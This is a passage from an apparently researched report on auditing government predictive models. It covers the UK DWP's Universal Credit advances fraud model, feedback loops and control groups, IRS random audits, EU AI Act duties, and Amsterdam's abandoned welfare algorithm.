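The figure of 2.9 is also hard to reconcile with the fairness assessment, which describes the sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this means half of each, the model could not appear more than twice as effective as the sample, because even with no fraud among low-risk requests, the sample's fraud rate would be half the high-risk rate. So either the department must have reweighted the results, or "equal proportions" must mean that it drew the same percentage of each kind, which would make the sample resemble requests as a whole. An auditor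 should ask the department which explanation is correct.

Either way, a model can be three times as effective as chance and still miss most of the fraud. Suppose it flags 10,000 of 100,000 requests, and caseworkers refuse 12 per cent of them, or 1,200. They also check 900 of the other 90,000, chosen by lottery, and refuse 28. The lottery picks one request in 100, so those 28 represent about 2,800 frauds that the model missed. The overall fraud rate is then 4 per cent, which makes the model three times as effective as chance. But it missed 70 per cent of the frauds, and 88 per cent of the people it flagged were honest. The department could replace these invented numbers with real ones from its control group.

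### Which claimants the model refers

An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, with details such as the affected age groups redacted.

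In the July 2025 assessment, the department calculated how likely the model was to refer a request from each group, and how likely a caseworker was to refuse it after a referral, both relative to a comparison group. The last column of the table is the product of the two, which is the relative number of refusals per request scored.

| Group (and comparison group) | Referral | Refusal after referral | Refusals per request |
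|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

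The factor of 49 is for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1 per cent of the data because they can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more reliable. The model referred their requests almost three times as often as those of people aged 35 to 44, and the referrals from the older group were much less likely to end in a refusal.

The department calls a result "good" if the two ratios move in the same direction, so it was satisfied with the result for couples, where both ratios are below one. This is a poor test. The model referred couples almost as often as single claimants, but referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to end in a refusal. If caseworkers judged correctly, many couples waited unnecessarily.

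The department did treat the result for non-UK nationals as a problem, and that result is harder to interpret. Their referrals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, as one would expect if the model were detecting a real difference in fraud. But an honest non-UK national was more than twice as likely as an honest UK national to face a review. A referral delayed approved payments by a median of one day, and the National Audit Office notes that claimants also have to find and provide additional evidence.

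This can happen even if nationality is not an input. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, says it saw classified information and was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. It closed its inquiry without further action. Its finding and the factor of 2.27 can both be right, because other details of a claim can differ between nationalities. Which input caused the referral makes little difference to a claimant who has to produce extra documents.

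All the refusals in the table followed a referral by the model, so they can't be used to estimate how much fraud it missed in each group. The control group could be used for that. If caseworkers refused 4 per cent of control requests from non-UK nationals and 2 per cent from UK nationals, referring non-UK nationals more often would at least match the apparent fraud. If the refusal rate were 2 per cent for both groups, the model would be over-referring non-UK nationals. The department has published the control result only as one overall ratio. Breaking it down by group would take a large sample, for the reasons in the 250-check example.

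Of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, age is the only one for which even the referral rates are known. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70 per cent of claimants have supplied it, and too few of the people whom the model referred had answered the optional equality questions.

### Whether the model learns from its control cases

The department promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. The choice of training data matters as much as the retraining itself. The National Audit Office reports that the outcomes of reviews go back into the algorithm. According to the transparency record, the model is trained on "historic Advances outcome data", but the department withheld the fields describing that data, citing an exemption for information that could help criminals. It has not disclosed whether the retraining includes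 control cases or how much weight they carry.

In the invented example, the unflagged requests contained about 2,800 frauds, of which the lottery found 28. If the department left out the control cases and counted every unreviewed request as honest, the new model would learn that unflagged requests are never fraudulent. If the department added the 28 without weighting them, the model would learn a fraud rate of 0.03 per cent, and flagged requests would look almost 400 times as risky as the rest. With the correct weights, they are about four times as risky.

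Training only on reviewed requests that the model flagged is less damaging, and could even reduce some of the disparities in the table. Referrals of people aged 55 to 65 often end in approval, so a retrained model could learn to refer fewer of them. But it would learn nothing about the kinds of request it had been passing, so it could keep passing some that it should refer unless its training also includes the control cases.

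The transparency record lists two triggers for retraining: a significant fall in performance and a disparity found in a fairness assessment. A sensible third would be a rise in refusals among low-risk controls, because a new kind of fraud that the model did not detect would appear there first.

The figures in the fairness assessment predate any such changes. The department has since sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, dated 10 July 2026 and listed as the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

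### Seven thousand refusals

A well-designed control group can show that a model works better than chance without showing that it is worth having. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that over three years caseworkers refused about 7,000 requests for advances that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. That is at most about £700 per refusal. In 2024–25 alone, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The National Audit Office found that DWP had no estimate of the model's cost because it could not separate this from its wider spending on data analytics.

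Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that such limited gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Amnesty International argued in evidence to MPs that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, while using the missing data as an excuse.

The department answers that its controls together have prevented far more fraud than the model has caught directly. It estimates that fraud in advances fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that the true figure could have stayed the same or risen. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the department's top official said that it has no "formal random enquiry programme" for measuring what proportion of requests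 are fraudulent.

That gap is surprising because the department already sends random cases to blinded caseworkers. If it knows each request's chance of selection, it can use those cases to estimate directly how much fraud remains. The sample may be too small for a useful estimate, or it may leave out requests that other fraud checks had already stopped. Both problems would be worth fixing, because the argument that the model is needed depends heavily on how much fraud remains.

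The answer to Selman's question also depends on how many honest people the model delayed, which the department has not published. If caseworkers refused half of the flagged requests, the 7,000 refusals came with 7,000 needless delays. If they refused one in ten, there were 63,000. Delaying 7,000 people by a day seems easy to defend for a saving of up to £5 million, but delaying 63,000 is much harder to defend, especially if many of them needed the advance to pay their bills.

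### The 2026 test on Universal Credit reviews

The department is now testing an AI model on a much larger task, identifying existing Universal Credit claims for review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 19 November 2026). The department says the model will only help to select cases and that staff will make all the decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

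These reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, involve more work for the claimant than a check on an advance. An agent asks for evidence, interviews the claimant and corrects the payment if it is wrong. Agents had reviewed over a million claims by the end of 2024–25, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

A model trained on those million reviews would learn from a skewed sample, since most of the reviewed claims were ones that the department's existing rules had flagged as risky. But the department already picks some claims for review at random, to check for new types of error. The National Audit Office described this practice in 2025, before the news of the test. If the department has recorded which reviews were random, they are the natural comparison for the new model and the most valuable part of any training data.

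A random sample would be cheap relative to the programme, on which the department spent £358 million over three years. A contractor reviewed nearly 155,000 cases between September 2024 and March 2025 for about £42 million, or roughly £270 each. At that price, the 3,000 random reviews needed to measure a 2 per cent rate to within half a percentage point would cost about £800,000. Random reviews also recover some overpayments, so the net cost would be lower.

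Blinding matters more here than for advances, because an agent can decide how many questions to ask in an interview. An agent who believes that a model chose the claim may keep asking questions until they find something. The department should mix model-selected and random claims in one queue and compare the time agents spend on each type.

In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That wording does not rule out the advances model, which refers requests to a caseworker for review, or a model that selects claims for Targeted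 Case Review. An auditor should ask about every referral that pauses a payment or requires evidence from a claimant, whatever the department calls it.

### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long audited some tax returns at random through its National Research Program. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to improve how it chooses other audits.

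In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The agency does not record race, so they inferred its probability from names and neighbourhoods, and the width of the range reflects the resulting uncertainty. They calculated the ratio from ordinary audit records and used the random audits to help determine whether greater underpayment could explain it.

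Ordinary audits can't be used to answer that question because the IRS chose which returns to audit. Auditing a random sample shows how much tax was underpaid on every return in it, including those the agency's usual methods would have skipped. Researchers can then apply a different selection rule to the sample and see whom it would have picked and how much tax those audits would have recovered.

Most of the disparity came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. Among these taxpayers, Elzayn and colleagues found that choosing returns with the most underpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Trying to avoid audits that find nothing tended to increase their audit rates, as did concentrating on wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax.

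A high hit rate is a poor reason to assume that an agency is auditing the right returns. If one return has a 90 per cent chance of a $500 error and another has a 50 per cent chance of a $10,000 error, an agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits will choose the first. It can expect to recover $450 from that return, but could have expected $5,000 from the second.

In 2023, the IRS told the US Senate that its initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. That September, its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, announced that the agency would substantially reduce audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain other credits, and would change how it selected them. Werfel left in January 2025, and the policy may have changed since. Researchers could check whether the gap has narrowed by repeating the estimate on more recent audits.

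### Audits that collect money and still learn

A separate random sample is simple, but it is as likely to pick a return that is almost certainly correct as one that might hide a large debt. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Peter Henderson, Ben Chugg and colleagues (2023) worked with the IRS and tried to use the same audits both to find large debts and to estimate total underpayment. Their method sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, gives riskier groups a higher chance of audit, and draws returns by lottery within each group. Because each return's chance is known, the agency can weight the findings to estimate total underpayment for all taxpayers.

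The table shows an invented version with 100,000 returns and enough staff for 1,000 audits.

| Predicted risk | Returns | Average underpaid tax | Audits | Weight of each audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | $5,000 | 800 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 9,000 | $1,000 | 150 | 60 |
| Low | 90,000 | $200 | 50 | 1,800 |

Auditing all 1,000 high-risk returns would recover $5 million. The mixed plan recovers about $4.16 million, so learning about everyone else costs about a sixth of the revenue. In exchange, the agency can find out that taxpayers underpaid $32 million in total, including $18 million from the low-risk group. Auditing only the high-risk returns would have revealed just $5 million of the underpayment.

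The weights also make the estimate sensitive to single audits. If one of the 50 low-risk audits finds a $10,000 debt, it adds $18 million to the estimated total. An agency can reduce this problem by auditing more low-risk returns, but then it collects less money. Henderson and colleagues simulated the method on the IRS's past random audits and found that it recovered about as much money as other methods while keeping the estimate of the total unbiased. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many samples, but the estimate from any one sample can still be far off.

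A mixed plan like this would suit a benefits agency that objects to "wasting" checks on safe claims. The agency would have to record each claim's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because analysts cannot reliably reconstruct it after the model changes. Staff must also complete all the random checks. If a busy office skips the ones that look pointless, the remaining sample is no longer random, and weighting it will give the wrong answer.

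### Predicting what happens if the agency does nothing

Random checks reveal outcomes that would otherwise stay hidden. Some outcomes come to light without a check, such as an injury that a hospital records or a second call to a child protection hotline, but the agency may prevent these from happening.

Suppose a city has 100 buildings with old boilers, and the gas company reports every boiler failure. Without a visit from the housing inspectorate, 40 per cent would fail within a year. After a visit, landlords make repairs and only 10 per cent fail. The inspectorate visits 80 of the buildings, so 8 of those and 8 of the other 20 have failures, or 16 per cent overall. Among buildings with newer boilers, which nobody visits, 20 per cent fail. A model trained on these records will rank the newer boilers as more dangerous, and an inspectorate that follows it will shift visits away from the old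 ones.

Amanda Coston, Alan Mishler and colleagues argue in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2020) that agencies should judge such models against a *counterfactual* outcome, meaning what would have happened under a particular decision. Here, the useful counterfactual is how many boilers would fail if nobody visited. The simplest estimate is the 40 per cent failure rate among the 20 old boilers that were not visited.

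To evaluate models, Coston and colleagues use a *doubly robust* estimator, which combines two imperfect sources of information. Let m(X) be a prediction of the failure rate without a visit for buildings with recorded characteristics X, and let v(X) be the chance that the inspectorate visits them. The estimate is the average, over all buildings, of

m(X) + [N / (1 − v(X))] × (Y − m(X)),

where Y is 1 if the boiler failed and 0 if it did not, and N is 1 for a building without a visit and 0 for the rest. Suppose m(X) is too low, at 30 per cent. It predicts 6 failures among the 20 unvisited buildings, but there were 8. Each unvisited building has a weight of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the 2 extra failures count as 10. Spread over 100 buildings, that adds 10 percentage points, and the estimate rises to the correct 40 per cent. The method works if either the prediction or the chance of a visit is right,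 so an error in one of them need not spoil the result.

The choice of outcome also affects judgements about fairness. Coston and colleagues show that equalising a usual error rate between groups can make the counterfactual error rates less equal, and they found that this happened in practice. An agency that adjusts its model to pass a fairness test could therefore leave one group with worse predictions of what would happen without help.

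Like any method that relies on past decisions, this one assumes that the file contains every important reason for the decision. If inspectors skipped 20 buildings because they had heard that the landlords were replacing the boilers, those buildings would rarely fail, and the formula would underestimate the danger in the rest. Using a lottery to choose some buildings to leave unvisited would remove that problem.

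Randomly selecting cases to leave alone is a much more serious step than randomly selecting cases to check. A tax authority can skip a random audit with little harm to anyone. A child protection agency cannot decently ignore a random share of its most worrying reports, so it has to learn about those from existing differences in how screeners decide, or from cases near a cut-off where the right decision was unclear anyway. For fraud, the counterfactual method cannot replace random checks, because an unchecked claim leaves no record of whether it was honest.

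### When the person checking is the source of the error

Choosing files at random does not affect what caseworkers decide about them. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 random claims in each of two groups, and 20 in each are fraudulent. Caseworkers catch all of these, but in the second group they also refuse 3 per cent of the honest claims as fraudulent, because the claimants' documents come from abroad and look unfamiliar. The agency records 20 frauds in the first group and 49 in the second. If it checked ten times as many claims, it would record 200 and 494, so its estimates would be more precise but would still overstate fraud in the second group.

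The advances model is open to this error. The department counts a referral as correct if a caseworker refused the payment, so the same decisions supply the model's training labels, its hit rate and its apparent accuracy for each nationality. Blinding hides the model's output from caseworkers, but they still see the claimant's details. If caseworkers were too quick to refuse non-UK nationals, referrals of those claimants would look more accurate than they were, and the reported ratio of 0.97 would be too high.

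The department could start by separating refusals where it confirmed fraud from refusals where the claimant did not supply enough evidence. It could also track refused claimants who ask for another advance. If a caseworker approves the second request on the same facts, the first refusal probably should not count as fraud. The department could also send a random sample of decided cases to a second caseworker who does not know the first decision. This would reveal inconsistent judgement, but not habits that both caseworkers share. To find shared habits, the department could add pairs of fictional requests that differ only in the claimant's nationality to the ordinary queue, and compare how often caseworkers refuse each version.

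## Audit a running system and decide whether to keep it

An agency that has kept a random sample can use it, along with existing records, to audit a model while staff are acting on its scores. The housing inspectorate, for example, has used its model for three years and retrained it every January. Each year it visits 200 buildings chosen by lottery from all 10,000, and the 800 highest-scoring buildings among the rest. The worksheet still shows the score.

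The auditor has already traced who produces the labels, and so separates *measured defects*, which an instrument detects, such as a gas leak, from violations that depend on the inspector's judgment, such as the loose handrail on Mill Street. The auditor also has the gas company's list of emergencies, which the company compiles without knowing the scores. All the figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
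|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged buildings with any violation (of 800) | 240 | 280 | 328 |
| Flagged buildings with a measured defect (of 800) | 128 | 120 | 104 |
| Lottery buildings with any violation (of 200) | 32 | 34 | 32 |
| Lottery buildings with a measured defect (of 200) | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Flagged buildings with a gas emergency (of 800) | 96 | 84 | 68 |
| Other buildings with a gas emergency (of 9,200) | 552 | 552 | 561 |
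| Flagged buildings that stay on the list if the model ignores past contact (of 800) | 640 | 560 | 440 |

### Compare flagged cases with random ones

The hit rate in flagged buildings rose from 30 to 41 per cent, while the rate in lottery buildings stayed at about 16 per cent. The agency would probably present this as a success in its annual report, since the hit rate in flagged buildings went from almost twice the lottery rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

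A feedback loop can produce the same widening gap if inspectors record more violations when they see a high score. The benign explanation is that the model improved as it learned from more visits. The lottery cannot distinguish between these explanations, because neither would change the citywide rate.

Measured defects help to tell these explanations apart. If the model were getting better at finding dangerous buildings, the share of flagged buildings with a measured defect, such as a gas leak, should have risen, but it fell from 16 to 13 per cent. The whole increase came from buildings whose only violations were matters of judgment. The number of these buildings doubled from 112 to 224. A stricter handrail rule does not explain the doubling, because it should also have raised the number among lottery buildings, which went only from 16 to 17.

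The remaining innocent explanation is that the model has become better at finding real handrail defects, because these and similar defects make up a growing share of the labels. To check, the inspectorate could send a second inspector, who hasn't seen the score, to 100 flagged buildings and 100 lottery buildings. If the second inspector records far fewer handrail defects than the first in the flagged buildings, but about as many in the lottery buildings, the score is probably influencing the labels.

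### Check an outcome the agency does not produce

In year 1, flagged buildings had gas emergencies at twice the rate of other buildings (12 per cent against 6 per cent). By year 3, their rate was only 1.4 times as high. The scores had become better at predicting what inspectors write down and worse at predicting emergencies, which would be expected if the model was learning the inspectors' habits.

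But the visits may have led landlords to make repairs, which would make even a good model look worse. The inspectorate can test this by visiting flagged buildings in random order through the year and counting only the emergencies that occur before each visit. If repairs explain the fall, buildings still waiting for a visit should have emergencies at about twice the usual rate.

One year of this would give only a rough answer. If the average wait were six months, the auditor would expect 48 emergencies at the year 1 rate and 34 at the year 3 rate, and chance could account for much of that difference. Repairs that followed visits in earlier years could also make the comparison less clear.

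### Measure how much of the score is past contact

The model's inputs include each building's earlier visits, complaints and violations. The auditor replaces these with the city average for every building, keeps the other inputs unchanged, and ranks the buildings again. In year 1, 640 of the 800 flagged buildings stay on the list. In year 3 only 440 do, so 45 per cent of the flagged buildings are on the list because of the inspectorate's own records.

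A growing share suggests the history route. However, neglectful landlords often stay neglectful, so a thick file may be a good warning of defects. The lottery can test this because it selects buildings with and without files. Over three years, 150 of the 600 lottery buildings had an earlier visit. Inspectors found measured defects in 12 of those 150 and in 36 of the other 450, which is 8 per cent of each group.

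In this sample, earlier visits did not predict measured defects. But with only 12 cases, the true rate for buildings with files could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 per cent. The auditor can say that the inspectorate has no evidence for giving past visits so much weight, but can't say that past visits are useless.

### Retrain without the cases the model chose

The auditor now trains one model on all 3,000 visits and another on the 600 lottery visits. Each model produces a list of 800 buildings, and 430 buildings appear on both lists.

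Part of that difference comes from sample size, not from letting the model choose its own training cases. A model trained on 600 cases will differ from one trained on 3,000 because small samples are noisy. To find out how much, the auditor draws many sets of 600 from all 3,000 visits, each with 98 violations to match the lottery set, and trains a model on each. On average, these models share 520 buildings with the full one, so sample size accounts for about 280 of the 370 differences. The remaining 90 need another explanation.

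If most of the buildings that only the full model flags are in the east, where the inspectorate has always sent most of its staff, the old pattern of visits is probably shaping the ranking. If they are spread across the city, a loop is less likely.

This comparison does not show which list is better. To find out, the auditor would have to check which model better predicts the defects measured in next year's lottery visits, because neither model has used that data.

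### Decide what would replace the model

Together, these results make a loop likely, but they do not show that the inspectorate should scrap the model. In year 3, inspectors found measured defects in 104 of the 800 flagged buildings. At the lottery's rate of 7.5 per cent, 800 random visits would have found 60. If the inspectorate replaced the model with a pure lottery, it would therefore find about 44 fewer dangerous buildings a year.

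Repairing the system looks more sensible than keeping it unchanged or scrapping it. The inspectorate could take the score off the worksheet, drop the count of earlier visits, and train the model only on measured defects. It should also compare the repaired model with a simple rule, such as visiting the oldest boilers first. If the rule finds 100 measured defects, the model adds very little.

The inspectorate should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the model. For example, it might withdraw the model if, for two years running, the rate of measured defects in flagged buildings is less than 1.5 times the rate in buildings chosen by lottery. Almost every bad result in this audit has an innocent explanation, and managers who have spent years on a system will be tempted to accept each one.

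### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning once they are on sale or in use. Developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

It is unclear whether this duty covers a model that an agency retrains once a year. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it as applying to online learning, where a model keeps updating as new data arrive, rather than offline learning, where developers train a model once on a fixed dataset. The inspectorate's model falls between the two. It could be described either as a series of fixed models that staff replace each January or as one system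 that continues to learn through annual retraining.

The second reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, because the danger comes from reusing the outputs, and waiting a year does not remove it. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide, presents a similar view. Its example of a loop is a hiring system that the owner retrains on the system's own output.

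An agency would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading, because other duties apply either way. Whether or not a system keeps learning, Article 10(2)(f) requires developers to examine their data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Nolte and colleagues add that feedback loops in offline systems may also breach Article 15(1), which requires appropriate and consistent accuracy throughout a system's life.

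None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as migration and access to essential services is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

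Systems already in use have longer to comply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the duties apply to such systems only after a significant change in design, but that public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits model put into use in 2027 could therefore go through three annual retrainings before the duties apply, unless one counts as a significant change.

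The list of high-risk uses also has gaps. It includes systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits, profile people in criminal investigations or help examine visa applications, but it does not mention models that score buildings. Software that marks map squares for patrol is the standard example of a runaway loop, yet it may also fall outside the list because it scores places rather than profiling people.

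Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the system's output and override it. The law does not require those people to be the staff who decide each case, so a separate data team could see the scores and provide the oversight while those staff stay blinded to them.

### What Canada and Britain make agencies reveal

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and relies mainly on impact assessments, such as the one IRCC completed for its visa tool. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The table compares the two policies on the facts an auditor of feedback loops needs most.

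| | Canada's directive | UK standard |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Departments must test the data and model for bias before launch, but need not publish the rule that defines a "yes" | The record describes the data behind the tool, but has no separate entry for who produced the labels |
| Retraining | Departments must update the assessment on a schedule, and when the system's function or scope changes | The record describes how the agency maintains and reviews the tool |
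| Control groups | Departments must monitor outcomes, but need not keep a random sample | No separate entry |

Canada requires departments to do more, while Britain asks for a more detailed description of the tool. An agency could comply fully with either country's rules and outsiders still couldn't tell whether the model learns from the cases it selected.

In its record for Britain's benefit advances model, the Department for Work and Pensions disclosed that it uses control cases, which the standard doesn't require, but withheld the description of its training data. Much of what is disclosed therefore depends on the agency's goodwill. Adding three entries to either scheme would help: who produces the label, what share of the training cases an earlier version selected, and the latest hit rate in a random sample. Publishing these would give fraudsters little help.

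### The case against deploying at all

Some critics think better audits would not fix the main problem. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about them on that basis. They argue that such systems are illegitimate by default, unless the developer can show how a particular one avoids a set of recurring flaws.

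*AI cannot predict the future* bases this view on a review of 387 reports, news articles and competition descriptions, which turned up 47 real applications. It takes the eight with the most serious consequences and checks whether each of seven criticisms, drawn from more than 100 papers, applies to them. One criticism is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. For example, a model may correctly predict that a county will remove a child without showing whether removal or help at home would be better for the child.

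Agencies defend these tools as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues judge the tools by the developers' own standards and argue that they fail "on their own terms". Self-confirming labels support this argument, because accuracy is much weaker evidence that a tool works when the agency's decisions help produce the outcomes being predicted.

The definition leaves out some systems that agencies use, such as housing models, which score buildings, and fraud models, which estimate whether a claim is false now. Both can have feedback loops, but the argument about predicting people's futures applies to them less directly.

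The main argument for keeping a model is that officials without one also act in ways that seem to confirm their beliefs. An inspector who thinks the east is dangerous will visit the east, find violations there, and feel vindicated. The experiment with Colombian police captains showed that this can happen without software. An agency can also freeze a model and rerun it on old cases, which it cannot do with an inspector's memory.

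This reply answers the claim that removing a model removes the loop, but it is a much weaker defence of any particular model, because it shows only that the alternative may be bad too. A model also applies the same mistake to every case, which removes the useful disagreement between officials.

A developer's justification might draw on two other works. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for an agency to discuss and answer in writing about whether the task is legitimate and the data suit it. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* argues that agencies should predict counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would happen under each available decision. Officials who disagree about what to do could then use the same predictions, which they cannot do if the predictions already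 contain a judgment about who deserves intervention.

Wang and colleagues seem right to put the burden of proof on the agency, especially where its own staff produce the label and the score controls the decision. If a model only sets the order of visits and runs alongside a lottery, an agency can meet that burden with evidence like the inspectorate's. Most agencies in the preceding sections have not collected such evidence.

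### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried harder than most to meet that burden before abandoning its model, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city consulted experts, tested for bias and left out gender, nationality and age. A council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed the project, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

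The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so its labels came from the city's own staff. The city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which analysed the model and its results. One of the 15 inputs was whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before, so the city's past decisions could also influence predictions through the applicant's history.

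In a first test, experts re-examined applications that the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent for Dutch ones. The share of flags that were wrong showed the opposite bias, at 40 per cent for Dutch applicants and 33 per cent for non-Dutch ones. The city reasonably chose the first measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. But for both measures, staff decided which flags were wrong.

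The city then reweighted the training data. Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones as worth investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups contribute about 50. The remaining non-Western applicants count for more and the remaining Western ones for less, which removes the link between nationality and the label from the data.

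With this method, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants in the test data at almost the same rate. But the method removes the gap between the groups whether caseworkers' prejudice created it or the applications really differed, and it does not correct any wrong labels.

The result did not last in a live pilot in 2023, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The first version had been biased against men and non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

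Lighthouse Reports traces the extra investigations to a threshold that was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had a "yes" label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed, because the pilot was small.

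The city stopped the pilot before retraining the model on the results, so the pilot does not demonstrate a feedback loop. It shows that a model can pass a fairness test on old cases and fail it within months on new ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. That left the city without its best comparison. Sending a random fifth of applications through the old process would have shown whether caseworkers' errors had shifted as well.

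In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs ended the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The project team had wanted another year of testing. Stopping was defensible because the model had failed at both its aims and each further month would have put applicants through needless investigations.

But the city went back to a process its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. An agency that stops using a model because of bias should keep measuring bias in the process that replaces it, using the same test.

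Public records may also keep claims that the evidence no longer supports. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, lists the model as out of use. Yet after an update in September 2025, the entry still said that the model picked out applications better than staff and treated groups more equally, which the pilot had contradicted.

### California, Oregon and Los Angeles

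California shelved a model for child protection hotlines at a much earlier stage. CSDA's *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept* lists the partners as the state's social services and public health departments, researchers, and the child welfare departments of Los Angeles, Monterey and San Francisco. A proof of concept runs on old records, so no screener acts on its scores and no feedback loop can start. Shelving the model then avoided the risk of a loop but produced no evidence of how large that risk was.

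Oregon stopped using a model that its hotline workers used to help decide child abuse cases. PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (2022) reports that the state chose a new process that officials said would lead to better and more racially equitable decisions. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny County's tool, which had inspired Oregon's.

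Counties can still use predictive models after their state shelves one. Los Angeles County now uses one after its hotline has decided which calls to investigate. The tool sorts new investigations by the probability of "future system involvement", according to *New analysis of DCFS data shows improvement in safety*, from the county's child protection department (DCFS). In 2025, the hotline sent about 30,000 of roughly 50,000 calls for investigation, according to the department's *LA County Risk Stratification Model* (2026).

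As with New York's ASAP tool, a low score does not prevent an investigation. The description of the outcome is also unusually accurate, since "system involvement" is what the agency and the courts do. The county should therefore not treat a fall in system involvement as proof that children are safer, because its staff could produce the same fall by closing cases sooner.

### Federal money for new tools

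More American agencies may soon face these decisions, because the federal government offered grants in 2026 for predictive tools in child welfare. CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, from a company that sells technology services, calls the funding "a promising opportunity" for agencies that lacked the resources. FREOPP, a think tank that supports such tools, stresses that trained professionals should make the final decision. That condition is sensible, but it does not remove the feedback loop when those professionals both see the score and produce the label.

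An applicant should check which outcome the grant's evaluation will measure and how long it will run. If the evaluation counts only removals or substantiated allegations, a tool could appear accurate because its scores influenced the staff decisions that produce those outcomes. The time limit is a harder problem, because if the model predicts removal within two years, a three-year evaluation could collect complete labels only for families scored in its first year. Counties could get earlier evidence by hiding the score from staff in a random share of cases from the first day and linking all cases to hospital records.
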